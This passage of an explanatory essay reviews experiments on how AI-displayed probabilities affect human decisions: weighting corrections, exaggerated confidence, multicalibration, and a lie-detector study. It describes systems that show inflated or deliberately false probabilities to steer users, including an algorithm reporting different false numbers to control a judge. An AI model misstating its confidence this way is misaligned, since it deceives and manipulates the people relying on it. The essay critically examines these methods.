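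displayed number = p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

They report an average error of less than one percentage point, but the formula is much less accurate for high probabilities:

| Calibrated probability | Weight if shown unchanged | Exact correction | Their approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
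| 90% | 79% | 97% | 99.8% |

For a calibrated 95% the approximation gives 101%, so a system that used it would have to cap the number.

They tested the correction on two groups of American crowdworkers, and each person judged 20 cases. In the rain task, 150 people saw the chance of rain on a given day and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people read about a borrower and rated how likely they would be to approve the loan. They then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Both groups then learned what had happened and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

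Each person saw one of five versions of the number:

- the network's raw probability
- the calibrated probability
- the calibrated probability with the weighting correction
- the raw probability with the weighting correction
- numbers like those in the third version, paired with random outcomes

For each person, Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the predictions and that person's ratings. Calibration alone raised the average correlation slightly in the rain task and lowered it slightly in the loan task. The version with both calibration and the correction had the highest correlation in both tasks. Its lead over every other version was significant, except over the raw probability with the correction in the loan task.

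Stated trust was lowest for the random version and did not differ significantly among the other four. The researchers suggest that people's actions may reveal their trust better than their answers do.

The correction may also raise the correlation by spreading the numbers out. Suppose people's ratings follow the number, plus random noise that varies as much as the number does. The correlation is then 0.71. If the numbers spread out by a fifth and people respond to them as before, it rises to 0.77. The random version had similarly spread-out numbers and a lower correlation, so spread can't be the whole explanation, but those participants could also see that the predictions were worthless. A better control would use a different formula to spread useful predictions out by the same amount.

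### A closer match can be a worse decision

A higher correlation means that people's ratings follow the predictions more closely, but not necessarily that people make better decisions. In the loan task, for example, a rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not, and a rating of 1 did the reverse. Ratings of 4 and 2 had half those stakes, and a 3 earned nothing. To earn the most on average, a participant should therefore answer 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not, and 1 otherwise.

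Suppose the predictions are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and participants know nothing else about the borrowers. The all-or-nothing strategy earns an average of $1.00 over 20 loans, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.87 with the predictions. A more cautious participant gives a rating of 1 to predictions up to 20%, a 2 to those up to 40%, and so on. Her ratings have a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions, but she earns an average of only $0.80.

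Nizri and colleagues compared the five versions by trust and correlation, not by earnings. They found that the correction made people's ratings follow the model more closely, but they did not establish whether anyone made better decisions.

### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

An earlier project, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), did measure accuracy. It had participants date paintings, recognise American cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes from census records. They answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answers. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

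The researchers first trained two small neural networks on thousands of such answers. One predicted whether a person would change her response after seeing the advice, and the other predicted by how much. They then used these networks to choose the constants α and β in

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × a + β)))

where a is the logarithm of the original odds on the recommended answer. A larger α makes confidence rise faster, and β sets a minimum. With β = 1, for instance, the display never shows less than 73%. The constants that worked best in simulation made the advice look more confident than it was.

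They tested this on 50 Americans per task, showing some the original confidence and others the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly every task. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

These gains probably came from people following good advice more often. On their own, people were right 64–73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice was right 78–90% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In the researchers' simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. With less accurate advice, exaggeration might do nothing or cause harm.

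Misstated confidence did do harm in an experiment with a weaker adviser. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people matched photographs to one of three cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time and whose average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. The AI's help improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

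Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that exaggeration raised people's confidence in the correct answer, a score that counts confidence in a wrong answer as negative. This score can rise even if people's judgement doesn't improve. Someone who is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.5 on every question averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. Reporting 0.7 instead raises the average to 0.42. The researchers say their method can mislead users and is not yet suitable for practical use.

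### Fitting the number to the reader's own confidence

These corrections treat all readers alike, whatever a reader already thinks about the case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, start from the reader's own confidence instead. They assume that a reasonable doctor never becomes less willing to treat a patient when either her own confidence that the patient is ill or the AI's confidence goes up. This habit leads to the best decisions only if illness does become more common as the two confidences rise. They call this property human-alignment. With H for the doctor's confidence and B for the AI's, perfect alignment requires

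P(ill | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(ill | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

A calibrated AI can break this condition. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

| | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts the disease | 5 of 50 ill | 40 of 50 ill |
| Doctor suspects the disease | 35 of 50 ill | 20 of 50 ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% are ill, as are 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. The doctor's opinion is also informative, because 55 of the 100 patients she suspects of being ill really are, compared with 45 of the other 100. If false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, she should treat the two groups in which most patients are ill. She would then make the right decision for 150 of the 200 patients.

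But for the patients she suspects, that means treating at 40% and not at 60%, a rule no sensible person would guess. A doctor who follows the reasonable habit can be right about at most 140 patients, by treating everyone except the 50 whom both she and the AI doubt. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist, although the proof doesn't show how often they arise in practice.

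Their remedy is multicalibration, which means calibrating the model separately within several groups of cases, here grouped by the doctor's own confidence. The AI would show 10% or 80% when she doubts the disease, and 70% or 40% when she suspects it. She could then treat everyone above 50% and be right about all 150. This requires her to tell the system her opinion first, and the engineers need enough past cases at each level of confidence.

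Unlike the weighting correction, this adjustment keeps the number true. Among the patients she doubted, 80% of those for whom the screen showed 80% were ill. The number now describes a narrower group of patients, defined partly by her opinion. She therefore has to treat it as the final estimate, because adjusting it for her suspicions would count them twice.

The evidence that alignment improves decisions is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez re-analysed 15,063 answers to the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Alignment was best for recognising cities, the only task in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

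The same researchers then ran an experiment with 703 people (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, saw a calibrated AI's probability that it was red, and could then change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

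That comparison is hard to interpret because biasing the cards changed people's own evidence as well as the alignment. A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its cards were biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, and only the AI's numbers differed, because they had been adjusted by multicalibration. This group made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, and the evidence for even that difference was weak when people's first guess had been poor.

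### What alignment does for learning

A doctor who learned how her patients fared could in principle discover even a strange rule like the one in the table. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (May 2026) proved in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that alignment can make such learning easier. They measure learning by regret, the total benefit a decision-maker loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

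Without alignment, the learner may have to work out the right action separately for every combination of her confidence and the AI's. With |H| levels of her own confidence and |B| levels of the AI's, there are situations in which any method of learning has an expected regret of at least the order of

√(|H| × |B| × T).

Under perfect alignment, she needs only one threshold for each level of her own confidence, and treats whenever the AI's number is above it. The paper gives an algorithm whose expected regret is at most of the order of

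√(|H| × T × log T).

Unlike the first bound, the second does not depend on the number of AI levels. If the AI reports whole percentages instead of multiples of ten, there are about ten times as many levels, so the first bound grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The proof concerns algorithms, and people may learn differently. It also assumes that the learner always finds out what the right decision would have been. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic may get a laboratory result that shows whether it was the right decision, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

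Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the algorithm on the answers from the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which was perfectly aligned. On every task except the census one, it had less regret than a method that assumed nothing about alignment. In the census task, the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence, so a single threshold could not express the best rule.

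### A lie detector that people resist

The theory assumes that people go along with an AI more as its confidence rises. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that does not fit this assumption well. The 373 participants each read ten accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as car accidents and operations. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, which the researchers described as either 54% or 89% accurate.

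The AI's verdict appeared on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", with the midpoint meaning undecided. Participants answered on the same scale. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the AI's, treating the whole scale as 100 points.

On average, participants moved 19 points towards "truth" when the AI's verdict was "lie", but only 5 points towards "lie" when its verdict was "truth". The more confident the accusation, the further they moved away from it. The scale could partly explain this, because someone who always halved the AI's confidence would move 5 points from a verdict 10 points from the middle, and 20 points from one 40 points from the middle. But that person would do the same for both verdicts, whereas the distance participants moved from "truth" verdicts did not vary significantly with confidence, so something about accusations also made people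 hold back.

Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how accurate the AI was. The researchers had assigned confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Participants had little else to go on, since people detect lies barely better than chance. If they had relied only on the stated accuracy and used the scale as a probability, they should have answered 54% or 89% in favour of the AI's verdict every time. The AI's marks were about 25 points from the middle on average, so it is possible to work out how far people should have moved:

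| Stated accuracy | AI's verdict | Average movement | Movement that the accuracy justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Lie | 22 points towards "truth" | 21 points towards "truth" |
| 54% | Truth | 8 points towards "lie" | 21 points towards "lie" |
| 89% | Lie | 17 points towards "truth" | 14 points towards "lie" |
| 89% | Truth | 3 points towards "lie" | 14 points towards "truth" |

People with the poor lie detector discounted its accusations by about the right amount but accepted its "truth" verdicts too readily. "Incorrectly reject" fairly describes only the people with the accurate detector, whose judgements separated truths from lies less well than the AI's did (an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90).

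Even those people's answers may have reflected something other than a mistaken belief. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants overestimated their ability to spot lies, that people assume honesty by default, and that they know a false accusation does harm. The last reason could justify their answers. At 89%, the odds that the person is lying are about 8 to 1. Someone who considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed lie should not accuse at those odds, even if she trusts the AI completely.

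However, participants were instructed to guess whether each account was true, and nothing happened to anyone they called a liar. Moving towards "truth" was an error as an answer to that question. An experiment could show which explanation is right by asking participants separately how likely a lie is and whether they would accuse the person.

A more extreme number might correct people's judgement if they undervalue the evidence. But if they are instead unwilling to accuse someone on 8-to-1 odds, the same change would push them into an accusation they have good reason not to make.

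### Whether an adjusted number is honest

The most obvious objection to the weighting correction is that it misinforms anyone who takes the number at face value. If it displays a calibrated probability of 80% as 94%, a user will expect about 6 failures in 100 cases and get 20. The approximation that Nizri and colleagues used displays a calibrated 90% as 99.8%, so its users would expect 1 failure in 500 cases and get 50. The correction most misleads people who follow statisticians' advice and weight the harm of each outcome by the displayed probability.

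Users may also learn to discount an inflated number. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence. Among those with an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Users who discount the number this way undo the developer's correction, and the developer would have to exaggerate more to restore its effect.

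Participants in that experiment could learn easily because they found out immediately whether the AI was right. A patient may wait months to find out, or never know. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, where participants got no such feedback, only 26% of those with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. So even if people learn to discount an inflated number when feedback is quick, it may keep misleading them when feedback is slow.

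A single correction can't suit everyone either. Kovach and colleagues estimated how much weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, each participant in their face-judging experiment gave to the AI. The weight was about 0.17 higher for people who thought the AI was 90% accurate than for those who thought it was 40% accurate. It was lower for people who were more confident in their own judgement.

The average may be wrong too, because researchers estimated γ from choices between gambles and not from reactions to AI. Li and Steyvers fitted a different formula to their participants' answers:

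log(odds that the AI is right, in the person's view) = b + w × log(odds the AI reports)

Before any learning, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which turn a reported 90% into 89% and a reported 50% into 65%. These people needed almost no correction at 90%, but the prospect-theory formula would have raised that number to 97% or more.

A system could instead learn how each reader weighs probabilities and adjust the number accordingly. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out when this would give an algorithm complete control over a person's decisions. One of their examples is a judge who is more lenient towards women. To get the same decision, equivalent to 0.4, for a man and a woman, the algorithm reports two false probabilities, 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her.

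Defenders of adjusted numbers can reply that a number should be judged by the belief it produces. If the true probability is 80%, and people who see 94% come to believe 80%, then showing 94% has informed them better than showing 80% would have. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their adjustment similarly, as a nudge that helps people absorb what the AI's confidence means. The reply has force, because we also judge an explanation by whether it leaves the reader with a true belief, and the same standard should apply to a percentage.

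But by that standard, the weighting correction may fail. The weighting function describes choices, and someone can believe that the chance is 80% while choosing as if it were 68%. Showing her 94% might lead her to the right choice by giving her a false belief. The reply would succeed only if people misunderstood the original number, but Nizri and colleagues recorded what people would do, not what they believed. Researchers could settle the question by asking participants how many of 100 such days would have rain. If those who see 94% answer "about 80", the display has informed them, whereas an answer of "94" would mean it has deceived them.

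If a developer announces the adjustment to avoid deceiving readers, a reader who knows that 94% stands for 80% will convert it back and give the 80% too little weight, as before. Xu and Dean similarly conclude that an algorithm can convey only a rough range to a decision-maker who knows that it has different aims and is steering him. The weighting correction therefore works only if the reader doesn't know about it. Recalibrating the number to the reader's own confidence avoids this problem, because the system can tell her exactly what it did: "Among past cases where doctors doubted the disease, as you do, 80% of patients with this result were ill."
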